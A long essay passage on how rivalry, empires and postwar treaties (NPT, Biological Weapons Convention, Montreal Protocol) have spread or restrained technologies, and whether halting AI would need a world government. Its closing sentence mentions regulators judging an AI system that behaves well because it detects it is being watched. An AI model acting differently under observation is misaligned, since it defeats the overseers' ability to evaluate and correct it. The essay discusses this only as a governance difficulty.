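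Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technologies faster when power in the world was less concentrated, that is, when several states were about equally strong rather than one or two holding most of the power. They argue that governments facing more competition fear attack or coercion, so they do more to bring in new techniques. In support of this, they found that government policies to promote adoption were related to concern about growing international competition.

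They also found that changes in concentration had what they call a "temporally causal" effect on adoption. This timing makes it less likely that new technology was changing the balance of power instead. It cannot rule out a third cause, because every country faces the same global conditions in a given year. If trade or communications improved while power was becoming less concentrated, that improvement might have sped up adoption everywhere.

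This is good evidence that rivalry gives governments a motive to welcome technology. But it concerns the speed of adoption, which can also be slow because a country lacks money, engineers or customers. A study of bans would have to separate the governments that refused a technology from those that could not yet use it, then check whether the refusals ended sooner when power was less concentrated.

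### The cost of war

If fear of rivals makes governments adopt technology, the wars that justify the fear count against the benefit. The people they killed included inventors such as William Gascoigne, who devised the telescopic sight and died at 32 in the English Civil War.

Works in Progress' *The entrepreneurial state* (2023) describes an attempt to measure what European cities lost and gained when they changed rulers. The economist Eric Weese and a colleague combined yearly maps of Europe's borders with population figures for 2,206 cities. Between 1000 and 1850, about 80 per cent of these cities changed rulers at least once, through conquest, revolt, inheritance or treaty. A city that changed rulers lost almost 30 per cent of its population compared with cities that did not, and usually took about a century to recover. After allowing for this temporary loss, the pair found a lasting gain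 of 20 per cent.

They give several reasons for the gain. More effective states tended to take over more cities, some cities ended up under rulers who cared more about them, and a change of ruler could break up groups that had held a city back. But the benefit shrank each time a city changed hands. Prague, which changed rulers repeatedly in the early seventeenth century, lost more than half of its 100,000 people over the century.

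City population is an imperfect measure of prosperity, because a well-governed city could grow by attracting people from a badly governed one. In that case, part of the 20 per cent came from people moving within Europe. City population also does not measure what the people who died had lost.

The study does suggest that rivalry can also end local restrictions when one state conquers another, a possibility the four-step argument leaves out. In the 1690s, traders on the Rhine had to pay customs duties about every six miles. These tolls ended because French armies occupied the region a century later and abolished them, not because German rulers had seen a neighbour grow rich without them. The French also abolished guilds in much of the territory they took over.

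Koyama agrees with Jones that China had fewer but worse wars than Europe. He adds that after the fall of Rome, Europe suffered fewer disasters that struck the whole region at once, apart from the Black Death and the Thirty Years' War. Division may have made such disasters less likely, because one government's collapse did not bring down the others. But the small Greek and Italian city-states, though rich, could not keep up with the cost of defence against larger neighbours, so Europe may have owed more to its medium-sized states than to its tiny ones.

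### Other explanations of Europe's lead

In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz argued that Europe and the richest parts of China had similar economies until late in the eighteenth century. He attributed much of Europe's later lead to its colonies, which supplied the produce of land that Europe did not have at home ("ghost acreage"). If he is right about the timing, Europe gained no clear advantage until it had been divided for more than a thousand years.

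Scheidel answers that division was also the reason Europeans had colonies. Rival governments had strong motives to send ships overseas, and trading cities such as Genoa supplied the skills. He thinks a surviving Roman empire would have used its navy against pirates and had little interest in exploration. On the timing, he can reply that division shaped Europe's institutions long before it affected incomes. Some economic historians also date the start of Europe's lead much earlier than Pomeranz does, though the whole dispute is about economic growth rather than technology bans.

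Rivalry is also central to Hoffman's account. He describes European politics as a tournament in which rulers fought constantly, learned from each war and improved their weapons, while states that could not keep up disappeared. This could explain why Europeans conquered so much of the world. The rulers he describes wanted better guns and paid for them, so they had no ban to overcome.

Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and R. Bin Wong, in *Before and Beyond Divergence* (2011), regard Europe's wars as a misfortune with an accidental benefit. Fighting in the countryside drove manufacturers behind city walls, where labour was expensive, and this encouraged them to use machines. Chinese manufacturers could stay in the peaceful countryside, where labour was cheap. On this view, the freedom to escape a ban played no particular part in Europe's adoption of machines.

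Their argument is hard to reconcile with the flight of industry to the countryside Ogilvie describes, since guilds had the most power inside the town walls. War may have given urban employers a reason to want machines while also keeping those employers within reach of the people who opposed machines.

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation depends much less on rival states. In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), they argue that liberty and growth require a strong state and a strong society that keep each other in check. They trace Europe's success to the assemblies of the Germanic peoples and the legacy of Roman law. Koyama thinks they give too little attention to the state system, but their focus on domestic politics does fit the bans that Parliament repealed after lobbying at home, such as the one on the gig mill.

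### What the tests leave unobserved

None of these researchers observed a government lifting a technology ban because a rival had gained from the technique. Only Blasutto and de la Croix measured the effects of a prohibition, and that prohibition outlasted the success of Italy's rivals. The direct evidence that a rival can defeat a ban is still limited to a few individual cases. The clearest are Frederick II's edict on the ribbon loom in 1749 and the end of Japan's shipbuilding ban in 1853.

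## Technologies restrained by many states at once since 1945

Cologne could not keep the ribbon loom out of Europe because Basel allowed it. If every capable state bans a technique, no place like Basel is left. According to the argument about AI, restraint on this scale would take more coordination than any polity in history achieved. How much coordination that is depends on the largest share of the world that any one polity has governed.

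### How much of humanity the largest empires ruled

Guinness World Records' *Largest empire by percentage of world population* ranks Achaemenid Persia first, with 44 per cent of the world's people around 480 BCE. The figure has no sound basis. *The Population of the Achaemenid Empire*, a post on the ancient history blog Book and Sword, traces the number of Persian subjects to an unsourced Wikipedia entry. Scholars' estimates range from 17 million people in 400 BCE to 35 million in 350 BCE, when the world had perhaps 100 to 200 million.

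The evidence for Rome and Han China is better. Scheidel suggests in *From the 'Great Convergence' to the 'First Great Divergence'* (2007) that the two empires together ruled perhaps half of humanity two thousand years ago. Han officials counted 59.6 million people in 2 CE, and Scheidel thinks Rome may have had 65 to 75 million by the middle of the second century. Estimates of the world's population at the time range from 170 to 330 million, so each empire's share is very uncertain.

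Among later empires, Qing China probably ruled the largest share of the world's population. Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, reports that 37 per cent of humanity lived within China's present borders in 1800, and the Qing ruled nearly all of that territory. He relied on a 1978 population atlas that may have undercounted other parts of the world, so the true share may have been nearer a third. Britain later built the largest empire by area, with 24 per cent of the world's dry land. It briefly had more subjects than China because it ruled India, according to *Engineer Empires (From 1800 Onward)*, a chapter in a 2024 book on the sizes of states.

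The table compares these empires with three treaties. The treaty shares are rough calculations from present populations, and the ranges for the ancient empires run from the lowest estimate to the highest.

| Empire or treaty | Date | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Achaemenid Persia | 400–350 BCE | 9–35% |
| Han China | 2 CE | 18–35% |
| Rome | About 150 CE | 20–44% |
| Qing China | 1800 | 33–37% |
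| British Empire | About 1900 | Just under 25% |
| Nuclear non-proliferation treaty, all members | 2026 | About 79% |
| The same treaty, members that gave up the weapons | 2026 | About 54% |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 2026 | About 97% |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 2026 | Almost 100% |

No empire is known to have governed half of humanity, and none is likely to soon. Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) found in *Population Density, and Connecting World and Top State Populations* that the most populous state's share of the world's population rose for nearly five thousand years but has fallen since 1800. Taagepera had earlier extrapolated the long decline in the number of separate polities to a single world state around the year 4000, but he warned that such an extrapolation is not a prediction.

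Comparing treaties to empires makes the treaties look stronger than they are in one way, because an emperor could tax and punish his subjects over anything, while a treaty member accepts a few specific rules and can usually leave. But emperors could not always control which technologies their subjects used. Ming emperors governed the Chinese coast and still could not stop people there from building seagoing ships.

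### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to hand the technology to an international authority. The authority would control uranium and other raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added a condition that no great power could veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working.

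The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the talks had stalled, and in August 1949 the Soviets tested a bomb of their own.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews other scholars' explanations for the failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Soviets had some reason to think so, because if the agreement collapsed, American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, while Soviet scientists would have stopped before testing one.

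Very few states could have built a bomb in the 1940s, but the plan still failed because one of them refused. A small number of capable states makes agreement easier only if none of them has a strong reason to stay out. Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson from the years 1944 to 1951, when governments shocked by the bomb seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed extreme.

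### Nuclear weapons

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, demanded much less than Baruch had. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their bombs for the time being but had to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return they gained access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop other countries getting the bomb.

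President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By January 2025 only nine had them, with 12,241 warheads in total, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). By a common estimate, about forty countries could build a bomb, so some thirty have chosen not to.

States that gave up nuclear weapons or never built them had different reasons. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, and it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon secret weapons programmes. Countries that sold nuclear equipment also restricted exports of the machinery for making bomb fuel. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as apartheid and its conflicts with its neighbours were ending.

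Argentina and Brazil show that rivals can jointly refrain from developing nuclear weapons. Each had worked on technology that could have led to a bomb, and each watched the other. In 1991 they set up a joint agency whose inspectors check both countries' nuclear material. By contrast, India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Pakistan stepped up its own programme, and both countries tested weapons in 1998.

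India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the NPT, so they did not violate it. Iraq and Libya were members but ran secret nuclear weapons programmes. The IAEA missed Iraq's before the 1991 Gulf War, largely because inspectors then concentrated on sites and materials that governments had declared. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

Iran is now the hardest test of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has enriched uranium to nearly weapons grade, while insisting that its programme is civilian, and has kept inspectors out of the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. In February 2026 the United States and Israel began a wider war against Iran, which President Trump said was meant to keep Iran from getting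 a bomb. That May, a conference of the treaty's 191 members ended without agreement, the third in a row to do so.

In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. According to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, 23 members voted in favour and Russia, China and Niger voted against. If the superpowers' common interest made the NPT possible, this division among today's major powers threatens it more than a failed conference does.

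Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* describes a petition to leave the treaty under Article X, which lets a member withdraw when extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The lawmakers said inspections had helped Iran's enemies choose targets. Whether or not they are right, a government that expects an air strike has a reason to keep inspectors away even if it is building nothing illegal. Iran's parliament was still debating withdrawal in November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

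The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has limited the number of nuclear powers, but no agreement has led every capable state to give up the bomb. Limiting the number is a considerable achievement if the danger grows with each new nuclear power. It would be far less useful for a technology with which a single state could cause a worldwide disaster.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins as weapons, and no great power has an exemption. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that the weapons had much military use, since germs act slowly and can drift back over the army that released them, and since the United States could rely on nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

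The Biological Weapons Convention created no body to check compliance. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The Soviet Union was also one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, and it was expanding its own biological weapons programme at about the time it joined.

The Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation called Biopreparat that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

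One of the programme's leaders, Ken Alibek, later said he had believed that the Americans were secretly doing the same. The American weapons programme had ended in 1969, whereas the German effort that Joseph Rotblat overestimated was real. Inspections might have corrected Alibek's mistake as well as exposing his laboratories.

The Soviet breach lasted almost two decades but did not start a general race, partly because it was secret, and governments feel no pressure from a rival's success if they do not know about it. The Americans suspected the Soviets after Sverdlovsk but did not restart their own weapons programme, probably because they still saw little use for one.

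### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were valuable industrial products, used in refrigerators and foam as well as spray cans. In 1987 twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only limited CFC production. Members later agreed to end production almost entirely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every country in the United Nations has now joined.

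The protocol used trade restrictions to make staying out expensive. From 1990 members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and from 1993 they could not sell to them. Suppose ten countries of equal size buy a chemical from a producer that stays outside. When two have joined, the producer can still sell to 80 per cent of its market, but when eight have joined, only 20 per cent is left. Each new member therefore gives the remaining countries more reason to join. Similar pressure worked against the ban in the earlier example of five rival states, where one state's departure led the others to leave.

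Basel had avoided the Holy Roman emperor's similar penalty on machine-made ribbon by making a deal in Frankfurt. The countries that signed the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, included the largest markets for CFCs, and their governments wanted the ban to work and supported the customs officers who enforced it.

Substitutes also made agreement much easier. A few large companies produced most of the CFCs, and the biggest, DuPont, came to support international limits when it expected to sell replacements. The cost of switching was a more serious obstacle for poorer countries. In 1990 rich members agreed to a fund to pay for it, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

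Governments report how much of the restricted chemicals they produce and trade, and scientists can check the reports by sampling the air, without inspecting factories. In 2018, scientists announced that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where factories had been using CFC-11 to make foam. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell again.

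### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult animal. Many governments then separately outlawed using the technique to create a child, but they never agreed on a binding worldwide treaty. France and Germany proposed one in 2001, but the United States and others would accept only a broader ban that also covered cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a declaration with no legal force, by 84 votes to 34.

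No confirmed birth of a cloned child has followed, although the United States still has no federal law that specifically forbids human reproductive cloning. The earlier calculation, in which at least one of fifty states will almost certainly allow a technique, assumes that they decide independently, but these governments had reasons in common. Most people found human cloning repugnant, and the procedure was plainly dangerous, since Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts.

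Countries also had little to gain from allowing human cloning. Cloning people would not have given a country a stronger army or cheaper goods than its neighbours. Couples who wanted children could use other fertility treatments, and scientists who tried cloning would probably have lost their careers. The bans may therefore have prevented very few births of cloned children.

A related technique shows how easily one person can break such a consensus. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His work had put China ahead of its rivals, so the punishment suggests that the government saw no advantage in the lead.

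### Nuclear power

No treaty has restricted the building of civilian reactors, and the NPT recognises a right to nuclear energy. Some people nevertheless think US regulation held back nuclear power in other countries. American companies designed many of the world's early reactors, and foreign regulators borrowed from American safety rules. When the United States made reactors slower and more expensive to build, it may have raised costs in other countries and deprived manufacturers of the orders that would have made later reactors cheaper.

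The timing is roughly right. American utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, then ordered no more for about three decades. Worldwide, reactor construction starts fell from around forty a year in the mid-1970s to a handful a year in the 1990s. But electricity demand was also growing more slowly than planners had expected, and interest rates were high. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 then turned voters in several European countries against nuclear power, independently of American regulation.

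France is strong evidence that American rules did not determine whether other countries built nuclear reactors. Its government decided on a large programme in 1974, and the country connected more than fifty reactors to the grid over the next 25 years, most of them based on an American design. South Korea also kept building reactors.

China is even stronger evidence. It had no reactor on the grid until 1991, but by 2025 it had nearly sixty and was building about thirty more, close to half of those under construction worldwide. It used French and American designs as well as its own. American regulation may have delayed nuclear power abroad, but it could not stop a determined government from building reactors.

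### Reach and sacrifice

The next table sets out what each kind of restraint asked of the states involved. The counts of capable states are approximate.

| Technology | Capable states | What they gave up | Verification | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 40 | A powerful deterrent, which nine states kept | IAEA inspections | Iraq, Libya, North Korea; dispute over Iran |
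| Biological weapons | About a dozen in the 1970s, dozens now | Weapons that many officers thought unreliable | None | Soviet Union; smaller programme in South Africa |
| CFCs | Some two dozen producers | Cheap chemicals with workable substitutes | National reports and air samples | Smuggling in the 1990s; eastern China after 2012 |
| Reproductive cloning | Perhaps a few dozen | Very little | No international system | No confirmed birth |
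| Nuclear power | About 30 with reactors | Electricity they could get from coal or gas | None, since no treaty restricts it | None, for the same reason |

Sovereign states acting together have clearly exceeded the reach of any empire. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers a larger share of humanity than the Qing or the Romans ruled, even counting only the members that renounced nuclear weapons. Restraining AI would require more coordination than any single state or empire achieved, but that is a weak objection because the Montreal Protocol required it too.

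Empires were no more permanent. Taagepera found that half of the large polities he studied held more than half of their peak territory for no longer than 130 years. The NPT has lasted only 56 years so far, but it is not obviously more fragile than they were.

The objection is much stronger when it concerns what states would have to give up. None of these cases involved every capable state giving up something that most of them badly wanted and could not replace. Nuclear weapons come closest, but the most powerful states kept theirs.

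However, we judge a technology to be of low value partly in hindsight. Nobody knows what biological weapons might have become after fifty more years of open competition, and Soviet leaders thought them worth a vast secret programme. Governments can also change what a technology is worth to others. American promises of protection reduced Japan's need for nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol's trade rules made CFC factories outside the treaty less profitable. Both measures depended on states that were rich or strong enough to offer protection or close markets, and that wanted the restraint to last.

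## Whether a lasting halt to AI would need a world government

No treaty signed since 1945 has led every capable state to give up something most of them badly wanted. Several writers believe that most capable states want AI that badly, and that only a world government could halt it for long.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Part of their reasoning comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Almost all inventions so far have been useful or a mixed blessing, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. As an example, Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. In that world, no government could remove the materials from circulation, and a few hundred determined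 people could destroy hundreds of cities.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states cannot watch their own people closely enough to stop a small group from doing what almost everyone condemns. They also have no reliable way to make one another cooperate when vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have varied motives, and a few would wreck civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves.

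The world has no way to make states cooperate, which is political fragmentation on a global scale. Jones thought fragmentation protected Europe from the mistakes of any one ruler, whereas Bostrom sees it as a weakness that a sufficiently dangerous technology would expose.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he thinks the remedy for a dangerous technology depends on who can use it. If only a few powerful states can use it, they need a way to enforce an agreement among themselves, but they need not spy on their citizens. If any small group can use it, every state has to police its own population, and a single state that refuses endangers the rest. AI could move from the first situation to the second, because training the most advanced systems now takes enormous data centres but may not always.

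### Barnett's argument

Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argued that a long pause would require strong global coordination and probably a world government, because any nation could become enormously rich by breaking the agreement to pause. He thought a pause of more than a few decades might require a global police state, though he called this conclusion uncertain. He saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, and he expected such a pause to do more harm than good.

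Coordination, world government and a police state are different things. States could coordinate through an agency with power over a single technology, as Baruch proposed for uranium. A world government could make laws about anything, and a police state watches individuals. Barnett's premises about states that don't cooperate support only the need for coordination. His argument that a police state would be needed depends on AI becoming cheap.

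### What a state would gain by breaking ranks

Barnett suggests that a nation which developed AI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. If the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, a country that started with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, would need to grow by about 15 per cent a year to do this in ten years. A country that started with 5 per cent of world output would need to grow by about 38 per cent a year.

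No country has sustained growth anywhere near 38 per cent a year for a decade. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the odds at about even that AI will push world growth above 30 per cent a year by the end of the century, mainly by adding workers that companies could manufacture. At 30 per cent a year, the larger country in the example would overtake the rest of the world within a decade, but the smaller one would not. The gain could therefore be very large, but a government deciding whether to cheat could not count on it. Rivals would also have years to notice and respond.

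A state's gain from defecting also depends on why the halt exists. If governments stopped AI because they feared it could kill everyone, a state that resumed development would endanger its own people too. Barnett thought the danger was low, so he thought a state would mostly gain by defecting. But governments would judge the danger differently, which would expose a halt to the unilateralist's curse, where the government least worried about the danger could break the halt even if most others thought that too risky.

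The best evidence from 2026 on the pressure to keep going concerns companies. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. By her account, safety testers then told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A year earlier, the company had changed its safety rules to allow it to relax them if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez argues that a company that holds back for even a week risks losing customers, investors and researchers to its rivals.

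This looks much like the pressure that early modern rulers faced. But unlike the rulers of Cologne and Basel, American companies have a government above them that could bind them all at once. A race among these companies is therefore an argument for national regulation, and only a race between countries could show that the world needs a common government.

### The comparison with tax havens

Governments have a strong shared interest in taxing capital, yet tax havens survive repeated efforts to get rid of them. Any country that cuts its rate attracts money from the others. Barnett reasons that if states cannot resist the modest profits of being a tax haven, they will not resist the much larger profits of AI.

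A small island can become a tax haven by passing a law, because the money needs no factory there. To become a haven for advanced AI, it would need specialised chips, a great deal of electricity and skilled engineers, and larger countries could refuse to sell it the chips. Tax havens also cost other states revenue without threatening their survival. States have acted much more forcefully over weapons than over tax havens. The United States and Israel went to war over Iran's nuclear programme without a world government to order it.

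The comparison with early modern Europe would be much stronger if AI became cheap to train. If a modest data centre were enough to train a dangerous system, dozens of countries could host one, and some would probably be willing to.

### The falling cost of training

Barnett expected that developers would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. He based this on an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ such operations a second. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so the brain of a thirty-year-old adult has done roughly 10²⁴ operations.

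In 2023 Barnett estimated that that much computing would cost around $1 million. Erdil and Besiroglu's hardware prices from the same year imply about half that. Barnett says the price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If that trend has continued, his $1 million would have fallen to between $350,000 and $500,000 by late 2026.

These figures suggest how far the cost of human-level AI might eventually fall, but they are a poor guide to its cost today, because nobody knows how to train it with so little computing. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the first systems that can replace human workers to need far more computing than a brain does.

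More recently, the economist Robin Hanson wrote in *AI pause regs look risky* (2026) that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen roughly tenfold a year for four years, with a range of threefold to thirtyfold. The cost of training AI, as opposed to using it, may have fallen at a different rate. Developers have also kept spending more on their newest systems, so the most advanced models have not become cheaper, even though the cost of a given ability has fallen.

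How long the high cost of AI could sustain a halt depends on what keeps improving during the halt. The next table uses Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for hardware and algorithms, the methods by which software learns. The algorithm figures come from image recognition and are very uncertain. The middle column uses Barnett's example of an international ban that raises the price of computer hardware by 1,000 per cent, or elevenfold.

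| What keeps improving | Years to cancel an elevenfold price rise | Years for costs to fall a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only, halving in price every 2.5 years | 9 | 25 |
| Hardware, and algorithms that need half the computing every 16 months | 3 | 9 |
| Hardware, and algorithms that need half the computing every 9 months | 2 | 6 |
| Everything, at Hanson's tenfold a year | 1 | 3 |

Erdil and Besiroglu think governments could enforce limits on training runs above about 10²⁷ FLOP for some time, since such runs need large facilities that are hard to hide. At their 2023 prices, a run of that size would cost about $500 million. A thousandfold fall would reduce the cost to $500,000, which a small company could afford.

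The faster rates in the table come from years when large amounts of money and talent were going into AI, which a halt would try to stop. If only hardware improved, governments would have about 25 years before costs fell a thousandfold, and longer if they also restricted chips. They might have six years if algorithms kept improving at their recent pace.

### What enforcement would have to watch

Barnett points out that much progress in algorithms comes from small experiments and freely shared papers. To stop this progress, governments would have to monitor researchers and suppress what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He quotes a scene from Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers can question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom thought this might soon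 be affordable. It would cost $140 a person per year, around 1 per cent of world output.

Bostrom designed the "freedom tag", a wearable surveillance device, for a technology that would let one person kill millions with household materials. AI development is easier to monitor as long as training needs many specialised chips running for weeks. Inspectors could count the chips without monitoring researchers, because a new algorithm would be of limited use to someone without the chips to run it.

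Copying is harder to control than training. Barnett notes that a finished system could spread cheaply and might run on ordinary consumer devices, since a human brain uses only about 12 watts. Some engineers say small models running on a single graphics card now write code about as well as the best models of a year earlier. Enforcing a halt that began before anyone had trained a dangerous system would mainly require monitoring data centres. If the halt began afterwards, enforcers might have to search private computers for copies, which would make Barnett's fear of a police state much more realistic.

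### What the regulation of earlier technologies shows

Erdil and Besiroglu looked for cases in which governments had regulated a technology that could raise output tenfold. They found very little, because few such technologies have existed, the closest being early farming and the machines of the Industrial Revolution. Their main example is Britain's failed attempt to keep its machinery and skilled workers at home. They expect AI regulation to be more like nuclear arms control, which slowed but did not stop the spread of the bomb, than like the regulation of nuclear power. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

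Britain's failure to keep its machines from other countries is weak evidence that a worldwide halt to AI would fail. The British went on using the machines, so foreigners could see that the machines were profitable and had working examples to smuggle. If every country stopped at the same point, no country would have more advanced AI for others to steal.

No group of states has ever jointly kept a technology of such economic value out of use, but none has seriously tried, so history offers little evidence about whether they could. Erdil and Besiroglu's stronger argument is that AI may offer both wealth and military power, which would give states an incentive to develop it.

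### The case for an ordinary halt

Others think a long halt could come about much less dramatically. After 1978, American utilities ordered no reactors for decades, and the nuclear industry stalled while the rest of the economy went on growing. Anyone who had known in advance that orders would stop might have wrongly predicted a war or a dictatorship. On this view, AI could stall in the same way under existing governments.

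This case begins with the fact that most of an industry's invention happens in a few cities, which need skilled people, investors and reliable laws. If regulation breaks up one of these centres, the work does not simply continue elsewhere. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective, supposedly because the best medical research remained in the West. Countries can copy an existing technology far more easily than create a new one, so preventing an invention should be easier than stopping its spread.

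This argument is weaker for AI in late 2026 because the industry has at least two centres. Hanson reports that some supporters of regulation would be content with a treaty between the United States and China, because they think only American and Chinese firms are large enough to matter. If the United States stopped alone, Chinese firms could continue without rebuilding Silicon Valley, because they already have their own laboratories and engineers. AI researchers can also work remotely more easily than vaccine researchers, and a finished model can cross a border as a file.

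The argument is stronger if both countries stop. Any third country would then have to lead a field in which it had only followed, without the two largest sources of money and expertise. Both governments could also prosecute their own citizens for working on AI abroad. Such an agreement would be hard to negotiate, but it would be a treaty between two governments rather than a world government.

France and China built nuclear reactors despite strict rules in the United States, so nuclear power is a weak example for the claim that a leading country's rules can stall a whole field. The example would be even weaker for AI if the second-place country wanted to take the lead.

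The precedents for an ordinary halt also cover at most about fifty years. Barnett has reportedly accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI research back for that long, but not for a thousand years. If so, the two sides disagree mainly about whether ordinary regulation could hold it back for centuries.

But fifty years of restraint would be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. If hardware kept improving at the same pace, that alone would make computing about a million times cheaper over fifty years, and the cost of enriching uranium never fell nearly that fast. Supporters of the ordinary halt reply that algorithms would improve much more slowly once money and talent left the field. That seems likely over decades, but in the first year or two researchers might improve efficiency quickly by trying ideas they hadn't had time for.

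Supporters of an ordinary halt say that an institution can last more than fifty years only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping. A police state would face the same problem, since it too depends on officials who believe in it. Force might therefore prolong a ban less than Barnett supposes.

### A pause of a few years and a permanent halt

A short pause can begin with a single company, as OpenAI's did. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its most advanced training on its own terms, move the staff to safety research and products, and resume if nobody else follows. This requires almost no prior agreement. Irving admits that companies would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' behavior, which they seldom like to do.

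Short pauses may also achieve little. Alexander (2023), in *Pause For Thought*, explains a common objection to a six-month pause. Chips would keep improving while the companies waited, so developers could train a much more powerful system as soon as the pause ended. People in the field call this a compute overhang.

A pause of several years would have to include every country that could train the most advanced systems at the time, which might mean only two. A halt of several decades would also have to include each country that later became capable, and any of them might refuse. A permanent halt would eventually have to control private groups as well, unless computing stopped getting cheaper.

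Hanson thinks regulation would reach the whole world fairly soon. He argues that even rules that only decided who could build the most powerful systems would "in effect require a world government", because many nations would have to obey and existing global regulators can scold governments but not force them to comply. His claim is too strong as a general rule, since the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions put real pressure on countries that stayed out, without a world government to impose them. But it is a fair warning about a long halt, because trade penalties might not outweigh a country's gain from AI.

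The length of a pause may also change after it begins. Germany announced a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, that became part of a complete phase-out. Barnett expects an AI pause to lengthen in the same way, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. A government that demanded proof could wait for decades, and the compute overhang would make it more nervous each year about restarting.

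### If the world could stop AI, what else could it stop?

Jones also argued that an empire's ruler could suppress a useful technique everywhere at once. A body able to stop AI worldwide would have that power over at least one technology. Bostrom acknowledges that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, opposes a global pause partly because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny.

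Hanson says in *This Time Is Always Different* (2026) that regions which blocked big changes have on average done badly, and that outside forces eventually removed the blocks. Japan's shipbuilding ban fits this well, since the shogunate dropped it when Perry's steamships arrived. A worldwide ban would have no outsiders to break it. But Parliament repealed the bans on gig mills and printed cottons mainly because of domestic politics, and a worldwide ban could end that way too if citizens could still vote, petition and argue.

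Hanson also says that we have never seen a committee that had the power to block a change until it seemed good and then allowed it. There are small counterexamples. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them once they had agreed on safety rules. The American government paused funding for certain dangerous virus research in 2014 and later resumed it. In both cases, though, the people in charge had a fairly specific risk to assess, whereas regulators of AI might have to judge a system that behaves well because it detects that they are watching.

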